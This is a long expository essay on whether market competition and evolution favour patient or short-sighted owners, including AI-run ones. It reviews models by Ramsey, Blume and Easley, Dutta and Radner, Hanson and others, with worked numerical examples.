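NBIM, the arm of Norway's central bank that invests the country's oil fund, calculates how the fund's ethical exclusions affect its returns. The exclusions bar the fund from companies that make certain weapons or tobacco, for example, or that do severe environmental damage. In its responsible-investment report for 2025, NBIM calculates that they have lowered the return on the fund's share index by 0.03 percentage points a year since 2006. Excluding companies for their products, mainly weapons, lowered the return by 0.04 points a year, while excluding companies for bad conduct raised it by 0.01. The exclusions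 have more to do with ethics than with time horizon, but a disadvantage compounds the same way in either case. At 0.03 points a year, a portfolio would take about 2,300 years to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical one without the exclusions.

The calculation requires the annualised rate of loss. Dividing the cumulative loss of 2.42 percentage points by twenty years gives 0.12 points a year, which is four times too high, because the cumulative figure is a percentage of the original investment, and that investment has since multiplied.

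Even the annualised rate is uncertain. A year earlier, NBIM's *Responsible investment 2024* put the cost at 0.01 percentage points a year, which implies a halving time of nearly 7,000 years. In 2024 alone, the exclusions raised the return by 0.30 points. The fund's ordinary gains and losses against its benchmark are also much larger than the estimated cost. According to NBIM's *Key figures*, the whole fund earned 0.28 points less than its benchmark in 2025, but 0.24 points a year more over 1998–2025.

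The trait also has to last for the disadvantage to compound. In November 2025, twenty years into the policy, the Norwegian government stopped the central bank from making new exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. The policy is therefore unlikely to last 2,300 years.

Some gaps are larger. American law generally requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, though Trammell notes that they can largely get round the rule. After 14 years, a foundation that spends the required 5% and receives no new donations will be half the size of an equally skilled investor who started with the same assets and spent nothing.

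Household savings rates are shares of income, so they must first be converted into rates of wealth growth. According to *What explains the decline in r∗?*, the highest-earning tenth of American households within a birth cohort save between 10 and 20 percentage points more of their income than the rest. If a family's only income is a 5% return on its wealth, saving that much more adds 0.5 to 1 percentage point to its annual wealth growth, so the ratio of a lower saver's wealth to a higher saver's halves in roughly 70 to 140 years. Families who also earn wages have more income for each dollar of wealth, so the same difference in savings rates makes their wealth diverge faster.

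### Common errors

One mistake is to treat a one-off cost as a permanent gap in growth. Suppose the wellbeing firm with the exercise app spends a tenth of its assets on a thorough medical review, then grows as fast as its rival. If the two started with equal assets, its share of the total drops from 50% to 47% and stays there. Someone who instead subtracted 10 percentage points from its annual growth rate would predict that the firm would be half its rival's size within seven years. The firm would make the reverse mistake if it counted the cost once when the review had to be repeated every year.

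Another mistake is to ignore entry. A group's share can grow because newcomers join it, even if its existing members do not grow. Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, found that this displacement by newcomers accounts for more than half of the rise in top American wealth shares since 1983. Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, separates the growth of fortunes already at the top from changes in rank and from the effects of death and population growth. Anyone estimating the advantage of short-sighted firms from their rising market share would need to separate these effects in a similar way.

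Zheng (2021) reports that about a tenth of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans drop off each year, and that only 20% of those on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list. If a tenth had dropped off at random every year and never returned, only about 2% would have been left by 2018, so some fortunes evidently last much longer than others.

New entrants can also keep a disadvantage from driving patient firms out of the market. Suppose patient firms start with half the market and grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly than short-sighted ones. Each year new firms take 3% of the market from existing ones, and patient owners hold half of that 3%. The patient share then settles at about 35% instead of falling toward zero.

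Leaving out taxes, inheritance and death exaggerates the effect in a similar way. Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g* summarises a model by the economist Charles Jones in which the concentration of wealth at the top depends on the gap between the return on wealth and economic growth, the tax rate, and the ages of the population. Age matters because a fortune compounds only until somebody spends it or breaks it up. With a 2-point advantage, an owner whose fortune lasts thirty years ends up 1.8 times as rich as someone who started with the same wealth but lacked the advantage. If the heirs then squander the money, the next owner starts from nothing.

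## Checking whether markets remove firms that do not maximise profit

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Managers often do something else, but a standard defence of the assumption is that competition will shrink and eventually close any firm that earns less than it could, so managers' intentions hardly matter. This is the *market selection hypothesis* applied to firms. If it is true, a company that gives up profit for a distant goal cannot last, however faithfully its AI pursues that goal.

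### What Alchian and Friedman argued

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) makes a modest version of the argument. When the future is uncertain, each decision leads to a range of possible profits, so there may be no single choice that maximises profit. For example, one plan may have a higher average profit but a wider spread than another. Markets select firms by the profit they actually make, which only has to be positive. A firm also has to beat only its actual competitors, which Alchian compared to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs.

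Luck can largely determine which firms survive. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and an onlooker may credit them with foresight. He also borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs are still playing. A company may have lasted a century through the same kind of luck, so its survival is weak evidence that its policies work, whether or not they are patient.

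In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley associate the stronger version with Milton Friedman. He wrote in 1953 that a business will prosper and expand when its behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns, and that otherwise it will lose resources unless outsiders replace them. On this view, economists can treat all firms as if they were maximising returns.

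The exercise-app firm that puts its customers' wellbeing first passes Alchian's test as long as it makes money, but it fails Friedman's if a rival could earn more from the same business. Friedman's version only works if the rival's extra profit hurts the app firm, and economists have proposed two ways this could happen. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson developed the first, in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable eventually become much larger than the rest. In the second, investors move their money to the most profitable firms, and the others can't raise enough to operate.

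### Growth from retained earnings

Blume and Easley's main model follows the first route. Each firm has one owner, buys inputs in one period and sells its output in the next. It can pay for inputs only with money kept from earlier sales, because nobody can lend to it or buy its shares. After each round of sales, the owner decides how much to consume and how much to leave in the firm. The owners foresee prices correctly, but their firms may follow various production rules, including wasteful ones.

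Let *β* be an owner's discount factor, and let *R* be the gross return on an extra dollar left in the firm, so that *R* is 1.06 when the firm earns 6%. Blume and Easley proved that owner 2's share of all capital shrinks to zero, and so does owner 2's consumption, if

(*β*₂*R*₂ / *β*₁*R*₁) in period 1 × (*β*₂*R*₂ / *β*₁*R*₁) in period 2 × … → 0

If returns are constant, this means that *β*₂*R*₂ is smaller than *β*₁*R*₁. An owner with a high *βR* gains a lot by waiting, so she puts off consumption, while an owner with a low *βR* consumes early. Total output in the model has an upper limit, so the first owner's consumption can't grow for ever, and the gap between them can keep widening only if the second owner's consumption dwindles. Nobody forces the second owner out; he prefers to do most of his spending early.

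Suppose a patient owner has a discount factor of 0.97 and earns 6% a year, so *βR* is 0.97 × 1.06 = 1.028. A rival with a discount factor of 0.90 displaces this owner only if the rival's own *βR* is larger than 1.028, which requires a return of more than about 14.2% a year.

| Rival's discount factor | Return the rival needs to match a patient owner earning 6% |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 7.1% |
| 0.95 | 8.2% |
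| 0.90 | 14.2% |
| 0.80 | 28.5% |

In Blume and Easley's numerical examples, owners reinvest a fraction *β* of all their wealth after each round of sales. The patient owner consumes 3% of her total wealth a year and the rival 10%, which is why the break-even return is so much higher. If both earned 6%, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the patient owner's would halve about every nine years. If the rival earned 15%, just above break-even, the ratio would rise, but it would take about 105 years to double.

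When two owners are equally patient, their discount factors cancel and the outcome depends on returns. An owner whose firm maximises profit then displaces one whose firm doesn't, provided that the maximiser never earns less on a given investment and keeps earning more by at least some fixed proportion. This is Friedman's conclusion with an extra condition. When two owners are equally good at making money, the more patient one displaces the other, as in some models of households that differ only in their discount factors. A wasteful firm with a patient owner can also displace a profit-maximising firm with an impatient one, which Friedman's argument does not allow for.

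The theorem counts against the claim that competition favours short-sighted owners, because they need a higher return than patient ones just to keep up. But it assumes that a short-sighted owner also consumes heavily. A chief executive who chases this year's sales bonus but pays no dividends could keep up with a much smaller advantage in returns.

### How selection changes prices

Returns also depend on which firms are left. If a firm is the only producer of something people want, the price of that product rises as the firm shrinks, and so does the firm's return. Blume and Easley note that two equally patient owners, each the sole producer of a different good, can't displace each other, no matter how badly they run their firms. A company that offers something its rivals don't is therefore safer than a comparison of average profits would suggest.

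Price changes can also prevent the market from settling down. Blume and Easley describe two efficient firms, each making mostly a different one of two goods that people want together. If the first firm grows too large, it produces so much of its good that the price collapses, and it makes a large loss while the second makes a large profit. In the next period their positions reverse. These swings continue indefinitely if the goods are complementary enough, which here means that a 10% change in their relative price shifts the proportions people buy by less than about 4%.

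The paper then adds two inefficient firms, which get less from their inputs than a suitable mix of the first two would. When the goods are even stronger complements, the swings ruin both efficient firms and only the inefficient ones remain. In one version, a newcomer with an efficient technology and a third of all the capital loses everything. If the two efficient firms merged, they could coordinate their output and drive the inefficient firms out.

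Blume and Easley chose these numbers to show what can happen, and nobody in the example can borrow to get through a bad period, so it doesn't show how often real markets select the wrong firms. It does show that survival alone doesn't prove efficiency, even in a simple economy without luck.

### When investors supply the money

Adding investors should solve this problem, since they can move money out of a firm before its bad period. But if they all forecast correctly, they never fund a less profitable firm, so selection has nothing to remove. Less profitable firms can exist in this version of the model only if some investors are mistaken, and those firms will close only if those investors lose their money.

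Investors who forecast badly may not lose their wealth. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a sensible investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of his savings into one efficient firm and the rest into an inferior one. The sensible investor ends up with all the wealth only if she starts with more than about 99.94% of it. If she starts with less, her forecasts are wrong because they leave out the mistaken investor's effect on prices, and the firm he favours often earns more than she expects. An investor who could forecast correctly whatever everyone else did would win in examples like this, but Blume and Easley think it is unreasonable to assume anyone can do that. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, also found that markets eliminate investors with inaccurate beliefs only under certain conditions,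 for example if risk aversion stays within bounds.

Some investors fund a less profitable firm on purpose. A foundation might cover the wellbeing firm's shortfall every year, the kind of outside support Friedman mentioned as an exception. The firm then lasts as long as the foundation can afford to support it. Depending on outside money is also risky, since investors may withdraw it after one bad year.

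### Dividends and bankruptcy

Blume and Easley's firms face no random losses. Dutta and Radner (1999) added them in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* and found that a firm which maximises profit is certain to fail, which is nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion.

Dutta and Radner's result depends on their definition of profit as the expected value of all future payouts to investors, with later payouts discounted. They use payouts because a firm's earnings are worth nothing to its investors until it pays them out. The firm holds a reserve that rises and falls with its earnings, and it goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. Each extra dollar in the reserve gives less protection against bankruptcy than the one before, and investors have to wait for their money, so above some level a dollar is worth more to them if it is paid out. The best policy is to pay nothing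 while the reserve is below this level and to pay out everything above it immediately.

The reserve then moves between zero and a fixed ceiling for as long as the firm exists. Each time it reaches the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it returns to the ceiling. The chance may be small, but it never disappears, so the firm eventually fails. Dutta and Radner proved that the expected time to failure is finite.

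A firm's expected life can still be long. Suppose a firm starts with a reserve of $1 million and earns $120,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $250,000. If its investors discount the future at 5% a year, the formulas in the paper give a reserve ceiling of about $1.05 million and an expected life of about 110 years. At 10%, the ceiling is about $710,000, so the firm pays out $290,000 immediately and lasts about 25 years on average.

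Now suppose that the firm pays a steady $60,000 a year instead. Its reserve tends to grow without limit, and its chance of never going bankrupt is

1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y* / *s*]

where *m* is average earnings, *w* the payout, *y* the starting reserve and *s* the variance of yearly earnings. This comes to about 85%. The safety is expensive for the investors. At a 5% discount rate, the steady payments are worth at most $1.2 million to them, compared with about $2.35 million under the policy that ends in certain failure.

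Dutta and Radner argue that the steady payer can still attract investors because firms differ in productivity. The market return only has to be high enough to attract money to the weakest firm that investors still fund, so a more productive firm can promise that return and have money left over. In their example, an entrepreneur pays investors the going rate but takes nothing for himself, and the money he leaves in the firm may keep it going after a maximiser would have failed. If new firms of both kinds enter every year, the long-lived ones accumulate while the maximisers keep failing, until practically all the surviving firms are non-maximisers. Friedman's argument would hold in this model only if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

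But this result is about the number of firms, and to judge who controls the world's resources we need to know who holds the money. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber profit maximisers, but the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth. A maximiser that fails has also paid its investors well, and they may have put the dividends into its successors. Dutta and Radner's main model also leaves out takeovers, and a company with a lot of idle cash is an obvious target.

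The disagreement with Nelson and Winter is partly about the meaning of "profit". Dutta and Radner point out that Nelson and Winter use it to mean earnings, and a firm that maximised earnings would keep every dollar. In Blume and Easley's model, profit-maximising firms get the highest return on the money their owners leave in them, and the owners decide separately how much to take out. In both models, a firm lasts longer if its owners take out less, other things equal.

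Patient shareholders take out less in a recent model. *Equilibrium Singular Dividend Control with Regime Switching and Bankruptcy under Non-Exponential Discounting* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) models a firm with two groups of shareholders, one discounting the future at 4% a year and the other at 12%. The firm alternates between good and bad business conditions. As the patient group gains weight in the firm's decisions, the reserve the firm builds up before paying dividends rises from about 0.56 units of cash to 1.07 in good conditions and 1.15 in bad ones. Disagreement among shareholders also raises the reserves. When the two groups' discount rates move from 7.6% each to 4% and 12%, with the average still at 7.6%, the reserves rise by about 9% and 11%, because the patient group's views count for more in valuing distant dividends. Chen and colleagues chose the numbers as illustrations,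 so the results show the direction of the effect but little about its size in real companies.

### Productivity gaps in real industries

Producers in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which would not happen if markets removed inefficient firms quickly. In *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, Syverson (2012) compares American plants within narrow industries such as saw blades. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. Syverson describes these gaps as persistent.

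Cunningham, Foster and their colleagues also found large gaps in labour productivity in newer American data, summarised in Conversable Economist's *The Dispersion of High- and Low-Productivity Firms Within an Industry* (2019). In the computer industry, according to the post, a firm at the 75th percentile is five times as productive as one at the 25th.

Even if markets quickly removed weak firms, there could be a wide productivity gap at any one moment, because new weak firms could keep replacing those that closed. Gaps that persist are harder to explain this way, and suggest that a firm can stay in business for years while being much less efficient than its best competitors. But low productivity does not always mean low profit, since an inefficient plant may pay lower wages or have loyal customers nearby.

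The productivity gaps are also weak evidence of what owners want. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed management practices at 32,000 American manufacturing plants and found that differences in management account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. Two fifths of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Those plants presumably answer to the same owners, so the owners' patience can't explain that part. The survey also found evidence that competition affects management, which could happen because badly managed plants close or because their managers improve.

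Earlier studies of which firms close could also make producers with high prices look efficient, because most data record a producer's revenue but not the quantity it produces. Suppose one bakery uses little flour and labour per loaf and sells cheaply, while another is wasteful but so popular that it can charge double. Revenue figures may make the second look more efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that efficiency and demand each affect survival separately, and that earlier studies had mixed the two together and understated both effects. They also found that young producers charged less than established ones, so revenue figures had made young producers look less efficient than they were.

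Markets therefore do select for profitability, but they remove firms that lack customers as well as firms that waste inputs. This helps a firm whose long-run goal appeals to customers, as the wellbeing firm's might.

### A firm that gives up some profit

Whether the market removes a firm that does not maximise profit depends largely on who pays for its other goal. Suppose the wellbeing firm's owners have a discount factor of 0.97 and would normally consume 3% of their wealth each year. If they spend that money on free physiotherapy for users instead, the firm reinvests as much as before and loses no ground to its rival.

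If the goal lowers the firm's return, whether it keeps up with a rival depends on how patient the rival's owners are. If they have a discount factor of 0.95 and earn 8%, a wellbeing firm with more patient owners keeps up as long as it earns at least about 5.8%, so it can give up 2.2 percentage points a year. If both firms' owners are equally patient, any permanent sacrifice makes the wellbeing firm fall behind in the model. But if it gives up only 0.1 percentage points a year, its size relative to the rival's would take about 750 years to halve.

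Some long-run goals also make a firm less likely to go bankrupt. Suppose the firm with a $1 million reserve that pays out $60,000 a year spends $20,000 a year on preventing accidents. Its average earnings fall from $120,000 to $100,000. If the spending also reduces the standard deviation of its earnings from $250,000 to $150,000, its chance of never going bankrupt rises from 85% to about 97%. If the same $20,000 goes to a cause that does nothing to steady its earnings or attract customers, the chance falls to about 72%.

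## Checking which degrees of patience survive

In Blume and Easley's theorem about firms, a short-sighted owner can make up for impatience by earning a higher return. Owners can't do this if everyone can buy the same assets and earn the same return. Economists have studied this case for almost a century, and their results are the strongest theoretical argument against the claim that competition favours short-sighted owners.

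### Ramsey's conjecture

In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey ended a paper on saving by guessing that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households earn wages, own capital and cannot borrow. The distribution of wealth can stay constant only when the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else spends exactly what they earn.

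Suppose two households each earn $50,000 a year in wages. One has a *discount rate* of 3%, meaning it gives a benefit about 3% less weight for each year of delay (a discount factor of about 0.97). The other has a discount rate of 5%. A household keeps its wealth constant only if the interest rate equals its discount rate. It saves when the interest rate is higher and runs down its wealth when the rate is lower. So at an interest rate of 4%, the first household saves while the second runs down its wealth. The growing stock of capital then pushes the interest rate down towards 3%. At that rate the first household has no reason to save more, but the second keeps running down its wealth.

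If the second household has $100,000 left at that point and values each doubling of its consumption equally (logarithmic utility), it will plan to cut its consumption by 2% a year. It starts by spending about $66,700 a year on an income of $53,000, and after about fourteen years it has only its wages left.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that, from any starting point, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time and keeps it. Their proof assumes that people adjust their spending continuously, as Ramsey did. If households decide only once per period, the economy can cycle or behave chaotically, and impatient households may repeatedly regain capital. In one example, even the most patient household keeps running out of capital. These exceptions limit the theorem, but they don't show that impatience is an advantage.

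The impatient household in Becker's model always has its wage. Bewley's 1982 model lets people borrow against future earnings, and the consumption of everyone except the most patient falls to zero in finite time. An owner who spent all their capital in an economy where machines did all the work would be nearly as badly off, since they would have no wage.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long this takes. If two owners have logarithmic utility and live only on their capital, each consumes a fraction of wealth equal to their discount rate. With discount rates of 3% and 5%, the more patient owner's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster, whether both earn a return of 4% or 40%. Faster growth from AI would not, by itself, make the more patient owner's share of their combined wealth rise faster.

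### Patience and accurate beliefs

Ramsey's households know what will happen. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied people who face uncertainty and may misjudge it. They proved that in complete markets, where people can bet on or insure against any event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, so it doesn't matter how much anyone dislikes risk. This holds as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

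In a later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley combined the two traits in a survival index:

*s* = log *β* − *I*

Here *β* is the discount factor and *I* is the relative entropy, which measures how far a person's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero if their beliefs are right. If one person's index is lower than somebody else's, their consumption shrinks to zero over time.

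Suppose each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and investors can buy one security that pays out in wet years and another that pays out in dry years. Each investor splits their savings according to the probabilities they believe in. The table shows the discount factor at which an accurate investor would keep pace with a mistaken one whose discount factor is 0.97.

| Mistaken investor's probability of a wet year | Discount factor an accurate investor needs |
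|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.58 |

An accurate investor with a discount factor of 0.90 therefore loses to a patient investor whose beliefs are slightly wrong, but beats one whose beliefs are badly wrong. In the first case, prices end up wrong because they come to reflect the beliefs of whoever holds the wealth.

A lucky few cannot preserve the wealth share of a fixed group of reckless investors forever, however rich they grow. DeLong, Shleifer and colleagues argued in 1991 for something like the opposite view, and Blume and Easley think they misused the law of large numbers. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet doubles the stake. A careful gambler puts 60% of their money on heads and the rest on tails, while a reckless one puts 90% on heads and 10% on tails. Average wealth grows by 16% per toss among the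 reckless and 4% among the careful, but a few people with improbable winning streaks account for the reckless average. The typical reckless gambler loses about 25% per toss, and the typical careful one gains 2%. In a reckless group of any fixed size, the winning streaks eventually end and the group's share goes to zero. The share need not go to zero if new reckless gamblers keep arriving with fresh money, as start-ups do.

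### Growing economies and missing markets

If the economy keeps growing, a third trait matters: how much a person dislikes uneven consumption. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years, and who would rather live equally well throughout, has a reason to spend now even with a very low discount rate. Blume and Easley's survey corrects the index for this. Among owners with accurate beliefs, the one with the lowest value of

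*ρ* + *γ* × *g*

eventually accounts for all the consumption. Here *ρ* is the discount rate, *g* is the economy's growth rate, and *γ* measures the dislike of unevenness. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility.

Suppose one owner has a discount rate of 1% and a *γ* of 3, and another has a discount rate of 5% and a *γ* of 1. In a stagnant economy the first owner wins easily. At 3% growth their scores are 10% and 8%, so the second owner wins, but slowly. Once the second owner dominates, the ratio of the first owner's consumption to the second's halves about every 104 years. At 20% growth it would halve about every six years.

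This is a gap in the case for patience, and very fast growth would widen it. The second owner is more short-sighted by the usual measure, but wins by leaving more money invested, so the advantage again comes from accumulation. A short-sighted owner who spends freely gains no advantage under the formula.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, built a similar index from patience, risk aversion and the accuracy of beliefs. When all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the long run, but Yan's calibrations show that eliminating them is "excessively slow". In the wet-and-dry example, an investor who puts the chance of a wet year at 55% has an index only 0.005 below that of an equally patient investor who knows the truth, so the first investor's wealth relative to the second's takes about 138 years to halve. Yan also found that if preferences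 differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently wrong can come to dominate the market.

Selection can go wrong more quickly if markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient investors can buy only one asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one investor believes it will triple their money. People in this example save more when they expect higher returns, so the optimist saves more than the realist. The realist cannot bet against the optimist's mistake, and the realist's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 3% in nine periods. Blume and Easley admit the example is contrived. They also cite Beker and Chattopadhyay, who found a case in which the market ruins a patient trader with accurate beliefs when the only assets are money and one risky security.

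Real markets are incomplete. An owner who correctly expects a disaster in forty years can rarely buy a security that pays out if it happens, so such foresight may earn nothing.

### How less patient owners can keep their wealth

In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up owning everything because all households face the same interest rate, which can equal only one discount rate. Households with different degrees of patience can all keep wealth if they earn different returns or have another reason to hold it. A progressive tax makes returns differ by taxing richer households at higher rates. Suppose capital earns 6% before tax. A household with a 3% discount rate adds to its wealth until it reaches the 50% tax bracket, where it keeps 3%. A household with a 5% discount rate stops when its tax rate reaches about 17%, where it keeps 5%. Both then hold their wealth constant, and the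 more patient household is richer but doesn't own everything.

Population growth can have a similar effect. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models newcomers who arrive without capital. Depending on conditions, either the most patient people own the whole capital stock or less patient people hold some of it too. The second outcome probably arises because newcomers dilute established fortunes, which can keep the interest rate high enough for less patient people to find saving worthwhile. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital moves the economy towards this outcome.

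For the claim about short-sighted owners, the most important exception is a taste for wealth itself. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, supposes that people enjoy owning wealth as well as spending it, perhaps for the status it brings. They then keep some wealth even when the interest rate is below their discount rate. With logarithmic utility and no growth, a person in this model holds

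wealth / yearly consumption = *a* / (*ρ* − *r*)

where *a* is the strength of the taste for wealth and *r* is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 3%, someone with a discount rate of 4% and an *a* of 0.05 keeps five years' worth of consumption. Suen gives everyone the same taste, but if it can vary, someone with a discount rate of 10% and an *a* of 0.35 also keeps five years' worth. An outsider looking at their accounts could not tell which of them was patient.

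The chief executive who keeps buying rival firms to feel important fits this description. Ramsey's argument doesn't predict that such a person will lose ground, because it assumes that impatient people want money only to spend it. Suen's model, which includes both differences in patience and a taste for wealth, also reproduces some key features of the American wealth distribution that Becker's cannot.

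### Why evolution has favoured discounting

Natural selection also favours growth, but it has not made people as patient as Ramsey's surviving household. Suppose a bird can raise ten chicks this year or eleven next year, with a 30% chance of dying in between. Waiting would give it only 7.7 chicks on average, so it should breed now. A landowner with the same chance of dying can let the timber grow for another year, because the trees, like other capital, will pass to somebody else, whereas the bird's capacity to reproduce dies with it.

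Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, work through a simple case. An animal divides its food between breeding this year and breeding next year. The genes that spread fastest are those that maximise

offspring this year + (*p* / *λ*) × offspring next year

where *p* is the chance of surviving to next year and *λ* is the factor by which the population grows each year. Growth matters because young born now can have young of their own by the time the later ones arrive. With a 98% chance of survival and 1% population growth, *p*/*λ* is about 0.97. The evolved discount rate is roughly mortality plus population growth, here 3%.

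An investor who discounts at 3% consumes part of what could have been reinvested. A bird that breeds early is in effect reinvesting, because its growth compounds through offspring. Selection favours the fastest growth in both settings, but in biology this means taking the early reward.

The numbers don't match human behaviour very well. As Robson and colleagues point out, the human population barely grew over most of the past 1.8 million years, and yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers ranges from about 1% at age ten to 4% at sixty. Experiments find higher discount rates than these figures imply. Their fuller model, in which parents share resources with their children, partly explains the gap because it predicts that young adults will be less patient than mortality implies and older adults more patient.

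Other models give different rates. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models family lines in an environment that can support only so many people. Selection there produces people who act as if every generation's welfare per head counted equally. According to Collins's *Natural selection and saving*, this implies a discount rate equal to long-run population growth, which Hansson and Stuart put between zero and a few per cent a year.

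Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, started from the argument, which Hanson also cites, that the genetic value of a benefit halves with each generation, and arrived at a discount rate of about 2% a year. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on the paper, showed that the 2% figure does not follow. If a mother of 25 halves the value of a benefit over 25 years, a mother of 30 should halve it over 30 years, which is a lower yearly rate, so the two can't both be indifferent between present and later benefits at the same interest rate. In the later model by Robson and colleagues, sexual reproduction may even make people more patient, because parents put more into their own survival.

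Patience can also spread through reproduction if it makes families richer and they therefore have more children. Galor and Özak argued in 2016 that this happened faster where farming rewarded waiting, and found that differences in historical crop yields help explain differences in long-term orientation today. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2020) applies the idea to the past eight centuries, during which real interest rates fell from around 12% to just over 1%. In their model, patient dynasties have more children and pass on their patience, and the growing supply of patient savers explains most of the fall. Stefanski and Trew also found in German survey data that people who call themselves patient have more children, even after controlling for age and income.

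This evidence supports selection in favour of patience only indirectly. The survey can't show whether patience leads people to have children or having children makes them more patient, and nobody measured patience in the fourteenth century. Even if Stefanski and Trew are right, the process takes millennia to finish, so it is far too slow to determine who controls an economy of AI systems.

A principal can be in the same position as either the bird or the landowner. A fund that passes its assets and instructions to a like-minded successor loses little by waiting. A leader who may lose office next year to someone with other plans has a reason to act now, even if they care a great deal about the distant future.

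### Hanson's prediction of long views

Hanson thinks competition will eventually favour the patient in culture and politics as well as in finance. He made an early version of this argument in *Evolved Preferences*, a 1997 mailing-list message. He wrote that an investor who reproduced without mixing genes would escape the halving per generation and be as patient as possible. As people find other ways to combine information, descendants of this kind should win.

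In *Long Views Are Coming*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson places the prediction in a longer history. Predators evolved to plan over part of a chase. Farmers learned to plan over a year, to have grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations now plan only a few years ahead. Hanson expects continued competition to produce actors that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and whose advantage should be large enough for them to dominate. He calls this a "race to the top", because each firm, nation or religion gains by learning to plan further ahead and needs no agreement with its rivals. Critch's boards, by contrast, all want to slow down but can't do it alone.

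Hanson blames the delay mainly on bad long-term plans, as he does when explaining why so few groups accumulate patiently. Planners have little reason to improve these plans, because the author of a fifty-year plan can retire comfortably before anyone finds out that it failed, whereas a failed five-year plan may wreck its author's career. Hanson adds that humans control most organisations and tend to act on short-term views.

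The survival index supports Hanson's explanation. A patient planner who is badly wrong about the world can lose to an impatient one who is right, as happened to the patient investor who thought 80% of years would be wet. Long-range forecasts are harder to get right, so planning far ahead may be a disadvantage until forecasting improves.

Exceptions may already exist, though this is disputed. One reader of Overcoming Bias cited university endowments as institutions that use high returns to extend their influence into the future. Another replied that endowments don't grow very fast, and that universities last because their status rankings hardly change.

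Hanson doesn't say when long views will arrive. This is a serious weakness if the question is what happens in the first decades of advanced AI, because a patient owner with a 2-point advantage needs decades to pull far ahead. Short-sighted owners could do irreversible damage in that time. Hanson worries that neglecting the long run exposes people to avoidable risks of extinction.

He suggests holding planners to account through prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and lose money if they are wrong, so that long views take hold sooner. If ordinary people can't learn to take a long view, he would consider freeing some organisations from tight human control and selecting those that plan well. He admits he is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans. Obedient AI could help with his first proposal by making forecasts more accurate.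 It conflicts with the second, because an obedient AI will plan only two years ahead if that is as far as its owner cares about.

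## Finding the conditions in which short-horizon rivals win

Ramsey's patient household ends up owning everything because it keeps what it saves. Many real owners manage money that other people can take back, and some can pass their losses on to others. Patience can stop being an advantage when outside funders judge by measured results, when losses or other harm fall on other people, when an early lead shuts out later rivals, when ownership is insecure, or when long plans are less reliable than short ones.

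### Managers who need a high share price

Managers may give up good investments to raise this year's earnings even when investors know they are doing it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models a company whose earnings have a lasting part and a random part. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast later earnings. Managers can raise this year's total by reducing next year's, for example by cutting the staff who look after existing customers. Investors can't see this directly, because the accounts combine spending on keeping customers with ordinary running costs.

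Investors expect some inflation and mark every company's earnings down to allow for it. An honest manager gets the same markdown as everyone else, so honesty lowers the share price and all managers inflate. Stein compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, managers reject any hidden investment that returns less than

*h* = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*)] × (1 + *πα* / *r*) − 1

where *r* is the return shareholders require and *π* is the fraction of their own shares that managers expect to sell at today's price. It can also stand for the chance of a takeover that would force them to sell. The last term, *α*, is the amount that an extra dollar of earnings now adds to investors' forecast for each later year.

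If shareholders in a mature company require a 10% return, *π* is 2% and *α* is 0.5, managers turn down hidden investments that return less than about 23.5%. At a start-up whose current earnings reveal little about its future, *α* might be 0.1, and the minimum falls to about 14.5%. If *π* is instead 10% at the mature company, the minimum rises to 83%. Few real companies can be that short-sighted, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

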